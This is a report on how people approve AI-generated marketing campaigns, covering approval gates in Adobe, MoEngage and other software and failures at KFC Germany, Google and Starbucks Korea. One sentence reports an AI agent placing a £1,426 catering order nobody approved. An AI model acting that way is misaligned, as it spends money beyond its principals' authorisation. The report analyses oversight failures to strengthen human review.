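# Human Approval of AI-Generated Marketing Campaigns: What the Approver Sees and How Approval Is Recorded

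## What a launch approval is and what AI changes

A marketing campaign is a planned set of messages that an organisation sends to a chosen group of people to get some result, such as more orders or sign-ups. Many organisations require a named person, the approver, to agree to a campaign before it goes out. The approver can approve the campaign, reject it or send it back for changes. The step at which the campaign must wait for the approver is the approval gate.

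Launch approval is older than generative AI. *Campaign Approval Management*, a guide from the marketing software company Zeta Global, describes a "maker-checker" arrangement that marketing teams have used for years, in which one person builds the campaign and a colleague checks it before it goes live. AI systems can now write the plan, choose the audience, draft hundreds of messages and prepare the launch, so the approver may be the first person to look closely at any of it.

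### From goal to launch

Suppose a shop wants to win back customers who have not ordered for 90 days. Someone first writes a brief, a short plan that states the goal, audience, message, timing and limits. This brief might set a 15% discount, a maximum of two emails per customer and a spending cap of £20,000.

The audience in the brief then has to become a list of real people. A segment is everyone who meets a set of stated rules, such as having last ordered more than 90 days ago and having agreed to receive marketing emails. The rules matter more than the segment's name, because without the consent rule the segment may still be called "lapsed customers" but will include people the shop has no right to email.

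The messages come next. The shop will usually want several versions of the same email, called variants, with different subject lines or pictures, or with wording suited to different customers.

Before sending anything, a careful shop also sets aside a holdout, a random sample of the segment that receives nothing, so that it can measure the campaign's effect. Suppose the segment has 100,000 people and the holdout takes 10,000 of them. If 2.6% of the 90,000 recipients place an order, that makes 2,340 orders. If 2% of the holdout also order, then about 1,800 of those 2,340 orders would have come in without the email, and the email brought in roughly 540. The shop has to choose the holdout before the launch because it can't take back an email to create a comparison group.

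What remains is to set the schedule, test the links, send a proof and launch.

### Three decisions under one word

Along this path, "approved" can mean that the plan is a good idea, that the finished material is fit to send, or that the campaign may go out now.

The UK government has a formal process for plan approval. Under the Government Communication Service's *Advertising, marketing and communications spending control guidance*, departments submit their planned campaigns between October and December, before the financial year begins. The Service rates each one red, amber or green. A green campaign counts as approved, subject to any conditions. Senior officials decide on amber cases and a minister decides on red ones, and the department must have the decision before it commits the money. An approved campaign gets a code that goes into every later brief. Because the control covers the cost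 of writing and designing the material, much of that material will not exist when the campaign is approved. The code is therefore evidence that somebody accepted the campaign's purpose and price, but not that the campaign's emails are accurate.

Approving the finished material means checking both the words and the recipients. Adobe Campaign, a program for sending marketing messages, lets an organisation assign these checks to different people. Adobe's *Manage the approval process* explains that a marketing manager might approve the content and a data analyst the target audience. The user has the system prepare the audience only after the content is approved, and the audience then goes to its own reviewer. This gives each check to someone competent to do it, but neither reviewer may consider the content and audience together. For example, an offer of free bets and a list of people with gambling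 problems can each look ordinary to someone who sees only one of them.

Adobe Campaign has another separate setting for authorising the launch. An organisation can restrict who may start the sending and can require a final confirmation after all other approvals are complete. This step is separate because things can change between those approvals and the launch. The discounted product may sell out, a customer may unsubscribe, or a colleague may change the subject line. A stale approval is one that no longer applies because the approved material has changed, and the person who authorises the launch is the last one who can notice it.

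Problems arise when people mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. If a director approved the plan in January but has not checked the price in the March email, a colleague who sees "approved" next to the campaign's name may well assume that she has.

### Which campaigns are consequential

Organisations cannot examine every message with the same care, so they need a way to identify the consequential ones. They can identify most of these from six features: the number of recipients, the money spent, regulated claims, sensitive personal data, vulnerable recipients, and whether the sender can recall the message.

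Money is the easiest to write into a rule. The British control starts at £100,000 in a financial year. The UK government's *Advertising, marketing and communications controls* (2023) applies that threshold to the whole campaign, even where a single element costs less, so a department cannot escape the control by splitting up the work. The control covers email and text-message marketing. According to *CO Commercial Assurance*, most of the Cabinet Office's spending controls ended on 1 April 2026 but the one for marketing stayed, so the government evidently still finds it useful.

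However, cost is a poor guide to harm, because even a cheap email campaign can be harmful. On 2 November 2021 the betting company Sky Betting and Gaming emailed an offer of 100 free spins for a £5 bet. According to the Gambling Commission's *£1.17m fine for marketing to vulnerable consumers* (2022), the offer went to 249,159 people who had unsubscribed from marketing emails and 41,395 customers who had self-excluded, meaning they had asked the company to refuse their business because they felt they were struggling to control their gambling. The fine was about £4 for each of these emails. The Commission's formal record, *Sanction for Bonne Terre Limited* (2022), uses the company's legal name and cites two rules. One requires all reasonable steps to keep marketing away from self-excluded customers. The other forbids direct electronic marketing without consent and requires the company to be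 able to prove that consent was given. Both breaches concerned who received the offer rather than its wording, so an approver who saw only the email could have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

The same mailing shows why recall belongs among the criteria. A company can take down a web page or pause an advertisement before more people see it, but it cannot take back an email that has reached the inbox. Vixio's *Probe Launched After Sky Bet Emails Bonus Offer To Excluded Players* quotes a Gambling Commission spokesperson who had heard about the mailing from members of the public by the following day. The company can send a correction or an apology, but that means sending another message to people who had asked not to receive any.

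All of this can happen without AI. Later that month Paddy Power, another bookmaker, sent self-excluded players a phone notification about enhanced odds on a football match. Fletcher reported in *Paddy Power fined for marketing to self-excluded players* that the company was fined £490,000 and attributed the notification to human error.

Sensitive data can be harder to spot than a vulnerable recipient, because it can be inferred from ordinary purchases. Easylife, a British catalogue retailer, treated 80 of the 122 products in its health catalogue as triggers. If a customer bought a jar opener or a dinner tray, the company inferred arthritis and rang to sell glucosamine patches. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that Easylife had used the data of 145,400 customers in this way without their consent, and fined it £1.35 million (ICO, 2022).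 After an appeal, the two sides agreed to reduce the fine to £250,000, but the ICO stressed that its findings stand, including that Easylife had no lawful basis for processing special category data, the legal class that covers health (ICO, 2023). An approver who saw "bought a jar opener" in a list of segment rules would have had to ask why it was there to learn that the company was inferring a health condition.

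Regulated claims are statements that the law or an industry code controls, such as what an investment may return or what a medicine does. A single wrong claim of this kind can be serious even in a small mailing.

The advertising trade also treats some uses of AI as riskier than others. The *AI Governance and Risk Management Playbook* (2025) from the IAB, a digital advertising trade body, covers segmentation, profiling and discrimination under their own headings, separate from "low-risk content creation". It makes sense for any one of the six features to trigger a full review, rather than combining them into a score. An average score would have made the Sky Betting email look low-risk, because it cost little, used routine wording and made no medical or financial claim.

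### When one system produces everything

Adobe, which sells marketing software to large companies, announced CX Enterprise Coworker on 20 April, describing it as "autonomous with human oversight" (Adobe, 2026), and put it on general sale on 10 June (Adobe, 2026). A retailer that wants a seasonal promotion states its goal, and Coworker assembles the audiences, creates the text and images, and builds the sequence of messages across channels. People approve the plan and launch the result. According to TechTarget's *Adobe releases Coworker marketing orchestration 'super agent'*, required approvals belong to a layer of fixed rules around the AI, whose own behaviour is probabilistic. Adobe has since made Coworker available inside ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot (Gilbane, *Adobe integrates agentic CX Enterprise Coworker into AI platforms*, 2026).

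The first change with such a system is that there is more to review. Adobe's *Create an email campaign*, a guide to a self-service version for smaller teams, puts the average wait for a first draft of an entire campaign at about one minute. A campaign with five segments, four emails per segment and six variants of each email has 120 texts. Reading them at two minutes each takes four hours, not counting the time needed to check the segment rules. Adobe also advertises that a single prompt can update messaging, offers and pricing across hundreds of web pages.

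The time available for approval may also shrink. On its product site, Adobe cites an unnamed financial services firm that wants to cut its campaign process from 116 days to 5, and an airline that wants to launch campaigns in under 24 hours, down from five to seven business days. These are targets from a vendor's sales material and may never be met, but they suggest what customers are paying for. Cutting the process from 116 days to 5 would raise a two-day legal review's share of it from under 2% to 40%. The Government Communication Service allows itself 21 days to decide on one case.

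The second change concerns the text itself. Language models can produce false statements in fluent prose, a problem known as hallucination. *The ethical use of AI in advertising*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists it among the recurring risks in a survey of AI policies across the advertising sector. A hurried human draft often has visible flaws, such as a missing price or a clumsy sentence where the writer was unsure of the facts, and a reader slows down there. A generated email that gives the wrong end date for a sale reads as smoothly as one with the right date. It is uncertain how far marketing approvers depend on such cues, though anyone who has edited other people's work will recognise the habit.

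Few approvers will read 120 emails, so most will rely on the review packet, which is everything they have in front of them when they decide. Adobe says that Coworker will build and validate an audience, estimate its reach, flag risks and show its reasoning. This information is useful, but it all comes from the system whose work is under review. If the system treats a data field that means "has an account" as if it meant "has agreed to marketing emails", the segment will include people who never agreed, and any summary or risk check that uses the same field will still show full consent. A second check catches errors to the extent that it can fail for different reasons than the first, and here both depend on the same misread field. Adobe also says that Coworker checks every action against a company's existing consent rules before running it, which should help when those rules and the underlying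 data are correct.

In the self-service version, this check fell to the user. Adobe offered it as a free trial until 1 October 2026 and told users to remove anyone they should not be emailing before they uploaded their list. It made them responsible for following email law, warned them against uploading sensitive data, and told them to always check outputs before sending. The trial guide described sending as "coming soon" and noted that there was no button for sharing a draft with a colleague, although users could export one as a document. The maker and the checker could therefore easily be the same person.

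The idea of a launch is also harder to apply when a system sends messages continuously. In April Adobe presented Coworker as a shift from separate campaigns to continuous engagement, in which the system watches for signals and acts on them in real time. If messages go out all year in response to what customers do, the approver is approving a set of limits rather than a scheduled launch, and will not have seen most of what people receive. The ability to stop the system once it is running then matters more, and Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechTarget that Coworker lacks the "kill switch" that a rival product offers.

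### A check or a signature

Requiring approval before launch brings in a second person who knows things the system doesn't, for instance that the product had a safety recall last week, and who can stop the launch. Naming the approver also makes clear who is responsible. In the betting cases the regulator fined the companies, and a company that has to explain itself to a regulator will want to know who approved the campaign and on what information. People may also read more carefully when their name goes on the result.

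The approver, however, may have 120 emails to review, a reassuring summary, a deadline and no particular reason to suspect an error. The likely outcome is a rubber stamp, an approval given without an examination that could have changed the decision. That would be worse than no approval if colleagues check less beforehand because they count on the approver, and if the approver is then blamed for an error that nobody in that position could have found. Commercial pressure also favors quick approval. When Adobe launched Coworker, it counted approvals as part of the "lengthy process" that holds campaigns back, and promised in the same paragraph that teams would stay in full control. On the product page, Adobe says that Coworker never acts without the user's approval, but also that it "automates approvals and handoffs". The second phrase most likely refers to sending requests to the right person,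 which is harmless, but getting requests to approvers faster doesn't give them more time to review each one.

Both sides could accept that a real review is one that could have ended in a "no", but an ordinary approval history does not show whether it could have. If an approver has passed all 300 campaigns submitted, the drafts may all have been good, or nobody may have read them. To tell which, the company would need to know what the approver does with a bad draft.

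## Two campaigns that went wrong: KFC Germany and Google's cheese advertisement

Outsiders seldom learn what an approver did with a bad draft, but after a public scandal the company usually has to explain how the campaign was released. In November 2022, KFC's German branch sent a promotion that, by its own account, nobody had approved. This was a bypassed gate, meaning that the campaign launched without the approver's decision. In early 2025, Google released an advertisement containing a false statistic and defended the statistic when a viewer objected. People who could have stopped that campaign had looked at it and let the error through, which makes it a failed review.

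The two failures need different fixes. A clearer review packet helps only if the approver receives it, and a stricter block on launching without approval doesn't prevent the approver from approving a campaign that contains a mistake.

### KFC Germany's alert

On 9 November 2022, the anniversary of Kristallnacht, KFC sent an alert to the German users of its phone app. Kristallnacht was the night in 1938 when Nazis across Germany and Austria began a pogrom in which they killed at least 91 people, attacked thousands of Jewish businesses and burned more than 1,400 synagogues. Snopes reproduces the alert's German text, which names the memorial day in its first sentence and invites customers in its second to treat themselves to more tender cheese with their crispy chicken. About an hour later, according to the BBC's *KFC apologises after German Kristallnacht promotion*, KFC sent a second alert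 apologising and blaming "an error in our system".

By the next day KFC was giving news organisations a different explanation. It said that it used a "semi-automated content creation process" linked to calendars of national observances, and that its internal review was "not properly followed", so a "non-approved" alert went out. AP reported that the company had halted its app communications while it reviewed its policies. ABC 17 News' *KFC Germany apologizes for advertising a Kristallnacht promotion* points out that KFC did not confirm the wording of the alert. The text therefore comes from users' screenshots, but the apology would make little sense if they were fake.

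The alert looks as if it came from a template that put the name of the day before a generic cheese offer, though KFC has not described the software in that much detail. Nothing in KFC's statement suggests that a language model wrote the text. The arrangement still resembles the continuous messaging that Adobe now advertises for Coworker.

Fortune (2022), citing the BBC, reported that a person was supposed to check each of these messages before it went out. KFC's procedures therefore required approval, but its software could evidently send an alert without it. Someone may have sent the alert by hand without asking for approval, or the software may have sent it on schedule before anyone read the draft. Some marketing software also approves a campaign automatically when no policy applies to it. KFC did not say which of these happened.

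A block in the sending software would have stopped this alert. Before sending each alert, the software would check for an approval of that exact text, and if it found none it would send nothing. Showing the approver more information would not have helped, because no approver decided on this alert. With the block, some harmless alerts would miss their slot whenever the approver was ill or busy, but missing a day's cheese promotion would do a restaurant chain little harm.

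KFC could also have blocked the alert earlier, by limiting the software to calendar days that someone had picked as suitable for promotions. A list of national observances includes both carnivals and days of mourning, and if staff only cross out the unsuitable days, any they forget will still trigger an alert.

KFC's review would almost certainly have stopped the message if KFC had followed it and the approver had seen the finished text, because few adults in Germany would miss what was wrong with it. An approver who saw only the template, with a blank for the day's name, might well have accepted it. The same is true of any system that fills in messages after approval, so the approver needs to see what the template produces for sensitive dates as well as ordinary ones.

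### Google's gouda figure

Google's advertisement was one of 50 videos, one for each American state, about small businesses that use its Gemini AI (Fortune, 2025). The Wisconsin video shows the owner of Wisconsin Cheese Mart working on his website. According to ZME Science, he asks Gemini for "a description of Smoked Gouda that would appeal to cheese lovers", and the answer shown on screen includes the claim that gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption".

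The figure is badly wrong. McGraw Hill's *Google Corrects Its AI Super Bowl Ad Before the Game* (2025) cites experts who consider cheddar the most popular cheese in the world, with mozzarella and Parmesan also holding a significant share. Even a reader unfamiliar with cheese statistics might doubt that one Dutch variety outsells all others combined.

Several people presumably approved Google's Super Bowl advertisement before it was finished, but the better evidence of a failed review is Google's reaction when a viewer challenged the cheese statistic. On 1 February 2025, a Google executive replied on X that it was "not a hallucination", that Gemini is "grounded in the Web", and that multiple sites carried the same figure. TechRadar's *Google fumbles Gemini Super Bowl ad's cheese statistic* reproduces the reply. A senior person had therefore considered an objection to this specific claim and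 still defended it.

The viewer complained that the figure was false. The executive replied that Gemini had not invented it, which did not address the complaint, since a figure Gemini took from elsewhere can still be false. McGraw Hill found the figure on Cheese.com and on the website of Wisconsin Cheese Mart, the shop whose product description Gemini was supposedly writing. Neither site gave an original source. Two websites that repeat an unsourced number are hardly better evidence than one, since one may have copied it from the other or both from somewhere else.

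Google then removed the figure before the television broadcast on 9 February. It said it had consulted the shop's owner and followed his suggestion to have Gemini rewrite the description. The new version called gouda "one of the most popular cheeses in the world". PC Gamer notes that advertisers now commonly put their Super Bowl spots on YouTube a week early, which in Google's case gave the public time to review the advertisement before it aired. KFC had no such interval because an alert reaches everyone at once.

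Android Central's *Google's incorrect Gemini response was actually faked entirely for Super Bowl ad* later concluded that the scene was staged and that Gemini had not produced the answer as shown. The owner told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, that Gemini had not made up the statistic. His statement fits both a staged scene and Google's account, in which Gemini took the number from the web. If Android Central is right, the defence of Gemini's sourcing was irrelevant, and the advertisement contained two false claims, one about cheese and one about what Gemini had done.

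An approver would have needed different information to catch each problem. For the number, the approver would have needed to see its original source, or a note that nobody had found one. The source listed beside the claim has to be whoever did the counting, because a link to Cheese.com would have looked reassuring without showing where the number came from. For the demonstration, the approver would have needed the saved prompt and Gemini's saved answer, with the date, to compare with the film.

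A simple software check could have helped with the number in the cheese advertisement by finding every percentage in the text and holding the campaign until someone attached a source to each. Software can't judge whether a source is any good, but it can stop a percentage from going unnoticed.

### Starbucks Korea's Tank Day

The tools have become much more capable since then, and some have begun to act without permission in small ways. Semafor's *Exclusive: How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent* describes a student's events project in which an AI agent placed a £1,426 catering order that nobody had approved. Two marketing failures of 2026 caused far more harm. In both, people used AI to prepare the campaign, and people rather than the AI launched it.

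On 18 May 2026 Starbucks Korea began an online promotion called "Tank Day" for a tumbler named Tank. On that date in 1980 an uprising for democracy began in Gwangju, and the military government sent troops and tanks against it. The slogan, which translates roughly as "Tak on the desk", made things worse because it echoed a 1987 police claim that a student died after investigators struck a desk with a "tak". He had in fact been tortured. The company suspended the promotion within hours, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae chief to become co-CEO of Starbucks Korea after botched marketing* (2026). Its chief executive had lost his job by nightfall, as Inside Retail's *How Starbucks Korea's 'Tank Day' became a masterclass in institutional failure* recounts, and weekly payments at its shops fell by 26.3%.

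Starbucks Korea did have an approval process. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *텀블러 홍보 문구, AI에 물어 작성”…연매출 3조 스벅의 해명* describes the findings of an internal inquiry by its parent company, Shinsegae. The proposal went from the commerce team's leader to a planning manager, then to the head of strategy and finally to the chief executive, and none of them objected. Seven people had to approve the campaign, and some did so without opening the email attachment containing the design. The company also skipped checks by its legal and social responsibility teams to save time.

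The case was therefore partly a bypassed gate and partly a failed review. Locking the launch button until the lawyers had answered would have prevented anyone from skipping the legal check. The approvals given without opening the attachment were rubber stamps. Putting the picture and slogan in the approval request itself would at least have shown the slogan to all seven.

The company settled the name and the date on 15 April, but the commerce team added the slogan on 8 May, ten days before the launch, and did not report it to the planning executive or to management (Inside Retail, *One week later, the Starbucks Korea boycott is still ongoing*). Any approval given before 8 May therefore did not cover the slogan. Software that cancels earlier approvals when the text changes would have sent the campaign back to the approvers. This would not have fully solved the problem, because the company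 had already paired "Tank Day" with 18 May more than three weeks before the slogan was added.

It is less clear whether more information would have helped. Koreans commonly refer to the uprising by its date, so a line on the approval screen reading "18 May: anniversary of the Gwangju uprising" would have given most approvers a fact they had known since school. If only some of the seven left the attachment closed, the others presumably opened it and still raised no objection. But approvers who know the anniversary may not think of it while checking a tumbler promotion, and the line would have put it next to the word "tank" when they made their decision. Starbucks Korea could have used a calendar of observances, like the one that prompted KFC's alert, to flag the date.

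AI's role is uncertain. Staff told the inquiry that they had wanted a rhyme for an existing tumbler slogan and had asked a generative AI tool about the wording, and that they had never thought of the uprising. MGR Online's *เทคทำพิษ! 'สตาร์บัคส์เกาหลี' เผยพนักงานใช้ 'เอไอ' ช่วยคิดแคมเปญ 'วันรถถัง' แต่ลืมว่าเป็นประเด็นอ่อนไหว*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, adds that it was unclear whether they had used the tool's advice. In any case, the staff gave sales reasons for choosing the date, and the company itself skipped the legal check.

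Shinsegae also had an interest in these findings, since carelessness is easier to apologise for than mockery. It said it had found no clear evidence of intent, but the company's chat system kept messages for only a week, so the planning conversations were gone, and three of the five commerce staff refused to hand over their phones. The Korea Times' *Shinsegae official questioned over Starbucks Korea's 'Tank Day' promotion* (2026) reports that in mid-June police were questioning the head of Shinsegae's audit team about the inquiry's results.

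### A mailing with no gate

Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singaporean food company, had no approval gate when it sent marketing emails on 25 April 2026 that exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers. According to The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*, an employee asked an AI tool to write a program that would send a mass email in batches, but did not tell it to hide the recipients from one another. The program put 1,000 customers on each email, and all of them could see the other addresses. Moving a couple of brackets would have corrected the code.

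Singapore's data protection regulator attributed the breach to human error, not a malfunction in the tool. It found that the company had relied on a single employee, with no supervisor to check the work and no policy on the use of generative AI. The employee ran a test but checked only the activity logs, which showed that the program was sending, and never looked at the content of the test email.

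An ordinary marketing review might also have missed this fault, because it was in how the email was delivered. The email would have exposed recipients' addresses even if the offer was accurate and every recipient belonged in the segment. An approver would have had to open a test email as a customer receives it to see the problem.

The company has since promised to send test emails to dummy accounts and to automatically block mass emails with several addresses in one field. The block is more dependable than the tests because it works even when everyone is in a hurry. The company also now requires at least two employees to check every bulk email before it goes out, but they could read the offer and approve the customer list and still miss the same fault if neither looks at the address line.

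## How marketing software builds the gate: Adobe Journey Optimizer and comparable products

Several marketing products can block a launch until someone approves it, which KFC's software evidently did not do. Adobe publishes detailed instructions for setting up this block in Journey Optimizer, a program for sending emails, texts and phone notifications. A company can require approval for single campaigns and for journeys, which are sequences of messages that each customer enters separately, for instance after making a purchase. How well this protects the company depends on a handful of settings, some of which are easy to get wrong.

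### From policy to launch

An administrator starts by writing an approval policy, a rule that determines which campaigns need approval and who can give it. Adobe's *Create & manage approval policies* describes a policy as having an "if" part and a "then" part. For example, if a campaign uses text messages, then the request goes to the compliance team. The policy takes effect only when the administrator activates it, and after that nobody can edit it without deactivating it first.

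When the creator of a campaign submits it for approval, its status changes to "In Review". According to Adobe's *Get started with journeys & campaigns approval*, nobody can then edit the campaign unless the creator cancels the request or an approver asks for changes. Either step returns the campaign to draft, and the creator must resubmit it. If the approver is away, the campaign waits until an approver acts or an administrator adds another approver.

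The lock addresses one of the problems at Starbucks Korea, because nobody can add a last-minute slogan to a Journey Optimizer campaign while it is under review. In a journey, the lock also covers the content of the messages. But Adobe doesn't say whether it covers shared items used in the campaign. Adobe's *Built-in permissions* lists separate permissions for editing a segment and for publishing a fragment, a reusable piece of content such as an offer banner. A company should test whether a colleague can change the segment's rules or the banner while the approver is reading the email.

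The approver receives an email and an in-app alert, and can open the campaign to review its content, audience and settings. Adobe's *Review & approve a request* describes this review as read-only, so the approver can't alter the campaign. To approve it, the approver clicks "Approve" and then "Approve and activate", which makes the campaign live. The approver can instead click "Request changes" and write a message to the creator.

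Approvers have no separate button for rejecting a campaign outright. A promotion for Kristallnacht would go back to its creator as a draft in need of changes, and the approver would have to explain in the message that no change would make it acceptable. The creator needs to know what to fix, but because approving takes two clicks and sending a campaign back takes some writing, approval is the easier choice for someone with 30 requests waiting.

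An icon on the review screen opens the audit trail, which lists the approval and change requests submitted for that campaign. A manager should be able to see later, for example, that the approver sent the campaign back twice. However, Adobe doesn't describe the trail as recording which parts of the campaign the approver opened.

### Campaigns that no policy covers

Journey Optimizer requires approval only if a policy applies to the campaign. If none does, the creator can publish it without asking anyone.

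A creator can also request approval and still get no review. According to a post by an Adobe employee (Adobe (2025)), a "Request Approval" button appears on a company's campaigns and journeys once the company activates a single policy. If someone clicks the button and no active policy matches, the software approves the campaign automatically. An Adobe support article for customers whose journeys went live this way describes the result as "bypassing manual review and triggering unintended activation".

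Suppose a company's only approval policy covers text messages. An employee finishes an email and clicks "Request Approval", expecting a colleague to read it. The software finds no policy for emails, so it approves the email without review. This is arguably worse than having no approval feature, because an employee who clicks "Publish" at least knows what the click will do.

Adobe recommends a catch-all policy, which has an empty "if" part and so matches everything. Each policy covers either campaigns or journeys, so a company needs one catch-all for each. These policies close the gap only at companies whose administrator knows it exists.

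The software would be safer if it held any campaign that no policy matches. Adobe's choice suits companies that want approval only for a few risky campaigns, because a hold would leave their ordinary emails stuck with no approver assigned. That would be annoying, but someone waiting for a stuck email will notice within hours, whereas the company may learn about an unreviewed email from its customers.

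Even a catch-all policy may not cover Journey Optimizer's orchestrated campaigns, which run as multi-step workflows. Adobe lists a permission to publish these but none to approve them, and the policy screen offers only journeys and campaigns as options. A company that uses orchestrated campaigns should check whether its policies apply to them.

The conditions in a policy are also a poor match for the six features that make a campaign consequential. An administrator can set conditions on a campaign's type, channel, tags, name and creator. The channel is useful because it separates emails and texts from web content, which the company can still change. But no condition covers the number of recipients, the money spent, medical or financial claims, or vulnerable people in the segment. The available conditions would not have separated Sky Betting's offer of free spins from any other marketing email.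 In October 2026 Adobe began offering some customers up to ten custom business fields for each campaign, according to its *CX Enterprise central release notes* (2026). A company could record a budget there, but these fields are not among the policy conditions that Adobe lists.

One workaround is to require approval for everything tagged "high-risk", as Adobe suggests. This depends on someone recognising the risk and adding the tag. An employee who hasn't noticed that a segment includes self-excluded gamblers will not add it. The tag is more reliable if the person who builds the segment adds it, because they have looked at the segment's rules.

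### When several policies match

If several policies match a campaign, Journey Optimizer uses only the one that the administrator activated most recently, so only that policy's approvers receive the request. Adobe therefore advises administrators to create the broadest policy first and the most specific ones last.

The employee's example of a retailer on Black Friday shows how adding a policy can remove a reviewer. The retailer starts with a catch-all policy that sends every campaign to its marketing managers and compliance team. It then adds a "Holiday Campaign Policy" with the holiday reviewers and marketing managers as approvers. This policy has no holiday condition and applies to any scheduled marketing campaign sent by email. Under the precedence rule, it replaces the catch-all for those campaigns year-round, so the compliance team no longer receives them.

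The employee presumably didn't intend this, since the post has "Bulletproof" in its title and promises complete confidence in approval coverage. If someone who works at Adobe can accidentally leave the compliance team out of the process, an administrator with less experience of the software probably can too.

Small edits can cause the same problem. Adobe's advice for moving a policy to the top is to make any minor change, such as adding a space to its description, then save and activate it. An administrator who corrects a typo in the catch-all policy therefore makes it the newest policy, and it overrides all the specific ones. A text message that should go to the legal team then goes to the marketing managers instead. While the catch-all is inactive for editing, the software will automatically approve any campaign that no other active policy covers.

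Adobe could avoid much of this by sending each campaign to the approvers in every matching policy. This would be slower, and an urgent promotion might have to wait for three groups of people. Companies want a fast track to avoid such delays. Under the current rule, a company could get most of the benefit by naming the compliance team in each policy that covers campaigns the team needs to see.

The fast track can let creators in effect pick their approver if they choose the campaign's name and tags. Adobe says that creators cannot choose which group receives their request, but it also suggests routing urgent campaigns to faster reviewers by a tag such as "urgent-promo" or a name that starts with "URGENT_HOLIDAY". The fast track is useful because the usual approvers may not be watching their requests on the evening of a flash sale. A condition based on the creator's team is harder to abuse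 because a creator can't rename the team.

### Who may approve, and who may edit

In Journey Optimizer, designated approvers can approve campaigns they created themselves unless the administrator has enabled "Block self-approval" on the policy screen. Adobe tells administrators to enable it. Each policy has its own setting, and only one policy applies to a campaign, so a company that wants a second person to approve every campaign has to enable the option in every policy. If the administrator forgets to enable it in the emergency policy, employees may be able to approve their own urgent campaigns.

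AI makes the option more valuable. If Coworker builds a journey under the account of the person who asked for it, that person is nominally the creator but may have read little of it. If that person also approves it, the journey may go out without anyone having read it closely.

Journey Optimizer also combines the authority to approve a campaign with the authority to launch it. A single permission, "Approve & publish Campaigns", covers both, and approving a campaign makes it live. A lawyer who only needs to check a claim must therefore be able to launch the whole campaign, and launches it by approving the claim. An administrator can name several reviewers in a policy, but Adobe says a request stays in review until "an approver" acts on it, which suggests that one approver is enough. If so, the lawyer could launch a campaign whose audience nobody has checked.

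Adobe Campaign, the company's other sending program, can separate these decisions. In September 2026 Adobe gave that program's web version separate approvals for the budget and the start of delivery. The advantage of Journey Optimizer's combined button is that an approved campaign goes live at once instead of waiting in a queue while the product's price or stock changes. This matters less for a campaign scheduled to start the following week.

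MoEngage, which sells software for messaging customers, has looser rules on editing. According to MoEngage's *Campaign Approval Workflow*, approval is off by default. When a company turns it on, employees with the "Marketer" role must send their campaigns to an approver and cannot edit them during the review. Anyone whose role allows them to create, manage and publish campaigns can be an approver, and can also edit a campaign under review and make it live.

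MoEngage lets everyone with a publishing role edit and launch a campaign. An approver who finds a typo can therefore correct it and launch without waiting for the marketer, but nobody else then checks the version that customers receive. MoEngage also states that only the approvers who received a request can approve or reject it. Even so, a manager who was never asked to review the campaign can apparently edit and launch it.

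Editing can also change who receives the message. The role of the person who creates a MoEngage campaign limits whom it can reach, but if an approver edits the campaign, the approver's role applies instead. In MoEngage's example, an employee with the "Developer" role creates a campaign that can reach only the test users in a segment. A manager edits it before approving it, and the campaign now targets everyone in the segment. If the segment has 100,000 people and 20 of them are test users, approving the campaign after even a small edit would send the test message to the other 99,980. MoEngage warns approvers to confirm the audience before they edit, but showing them the old and new recipient numbers and asking them to accept the change would be safer.

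MoEngage's approval process also leaves out some channels, including Google Ads and Facebook audiences. A company that turns it on may wrongly assume that an approver reviews all its marketing.

### Approving the brief

Bloomreach, another marketing software company, asks for approval much earlier. A user describes a campaign to its Campaign Agent in ordinary language, and the software writes a brief. Bloomreach's *Review the Campaign Agent brief* explains that the user can refine this brief in conversation and then click "Approve and build". The software writes the emails and sets up the campaign's timing and branches only after that click.

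The brief is more specific than many that people write. It contains an objective, a key message, the tone, the timing, and rules for when a customer enters and leaves the campaign. In the shop's campaign for lapsed customers, someone would enter after 90 days without an order and leave after ordering. A reader might well notice that the brief doesn't mention consent to marketing emails, and could fix this by adding one sentence because no emails have been written yet.

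However, the user cannot approve the wording at this stage because it hasn't been written. Bloomreach says the key message includes examples but is not the final content. If the software later wrote that gouda makes up more than half of the world's cheese consumption, that claim would first appear after somebody had approved the brief. Bloomreach does direct users to review the generated campaign, but a colleague might see that the brief was approved and treat this review as a formality.

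Some of the timing is also undecided at approval. For abandoned-cart campaigns, the brief can include a feature that uses AI to pick each customer's delivery time within a set range. The user can turn it off before clicking "Approve and build". If the user leaves it on, the approval covers the range but not the hour each customer gets the email.

Salesforce, another large seller of marketing software, has a training workshop called *Campaign Creation* in which one participant pastes in a goal for an outdoor clothing shop and clicks "Confirm" three times as the company's AI, Agentforce, drafts a brief and a campaign. The first click saves the brief, the second creates a draft campaign and the third saves that draft. The participant then picks the segment, limits it to people aged 25 or over, edits the email, adds a picture and connects the email to a subscription that records customers' consent.

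All three confirmations therefore come before the participant has decided who will receive the email or what it will look like. None of them authorises sending, and they are probably only meant to stop the AI from saving things the user doesn't want. The instructions tell the participant to click "Confirm" when prompted but don't include a step for reading the brief first, so the exercise gives people practice in confirming things they haven't read. That is forgivable in a workshop where nothing reaches a customer, but a company should not count those clicks as reviews or launch approval. Salesforce notes that companies can add approval steps by modifying the process that generates the brief.

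Microsoft avoids part of the problem by limiting what its AI does. In Microsoft's *Journey Creation Agent*, the AI proposes a journey from the company's existing segments and messages, and the user reviews, refines and publishes it. The current release doesn't create segments or write content. A company could have people check each email and segment beforehand, so the approver would only need to judge the timing and the combination. The combination would still need care, because the company's library would contain both the free bets and the list of people with gambling problems, and the AI could propose sending one to the other.

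### What Coworker adds and what it can launch

Adobe claims on its product page that Coworker inherits a company's existing approval workflows, holds its work at "configurable checkpoints" until the right person approves, and escalates when needed. It also claims that a searchable log records every action, policy decision and human approval. If the log works as described, it would be more useful than Journey Optimizer's list of requests, because an investigator could see what the AI had done before anyone asked for approval. But if Coworker does inherit the existing workflows, it presumably inherits their gaps, so a campaign that no policy covers would still go without review.

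Adobe's *Choose an experience* describes three versions of Coworker. Coworker Projects, which coordinates approvals and governance across teams, is the most concerned with approval and the hardest to get, as it is in limited availability. Coworker Chat is on general sale, and Adobe's staff define a company's approval workflows when they set up the product. The self-service version, now called Coworker for teams, is a free trial in North America, which Adobe has extended to 31 December 2026.

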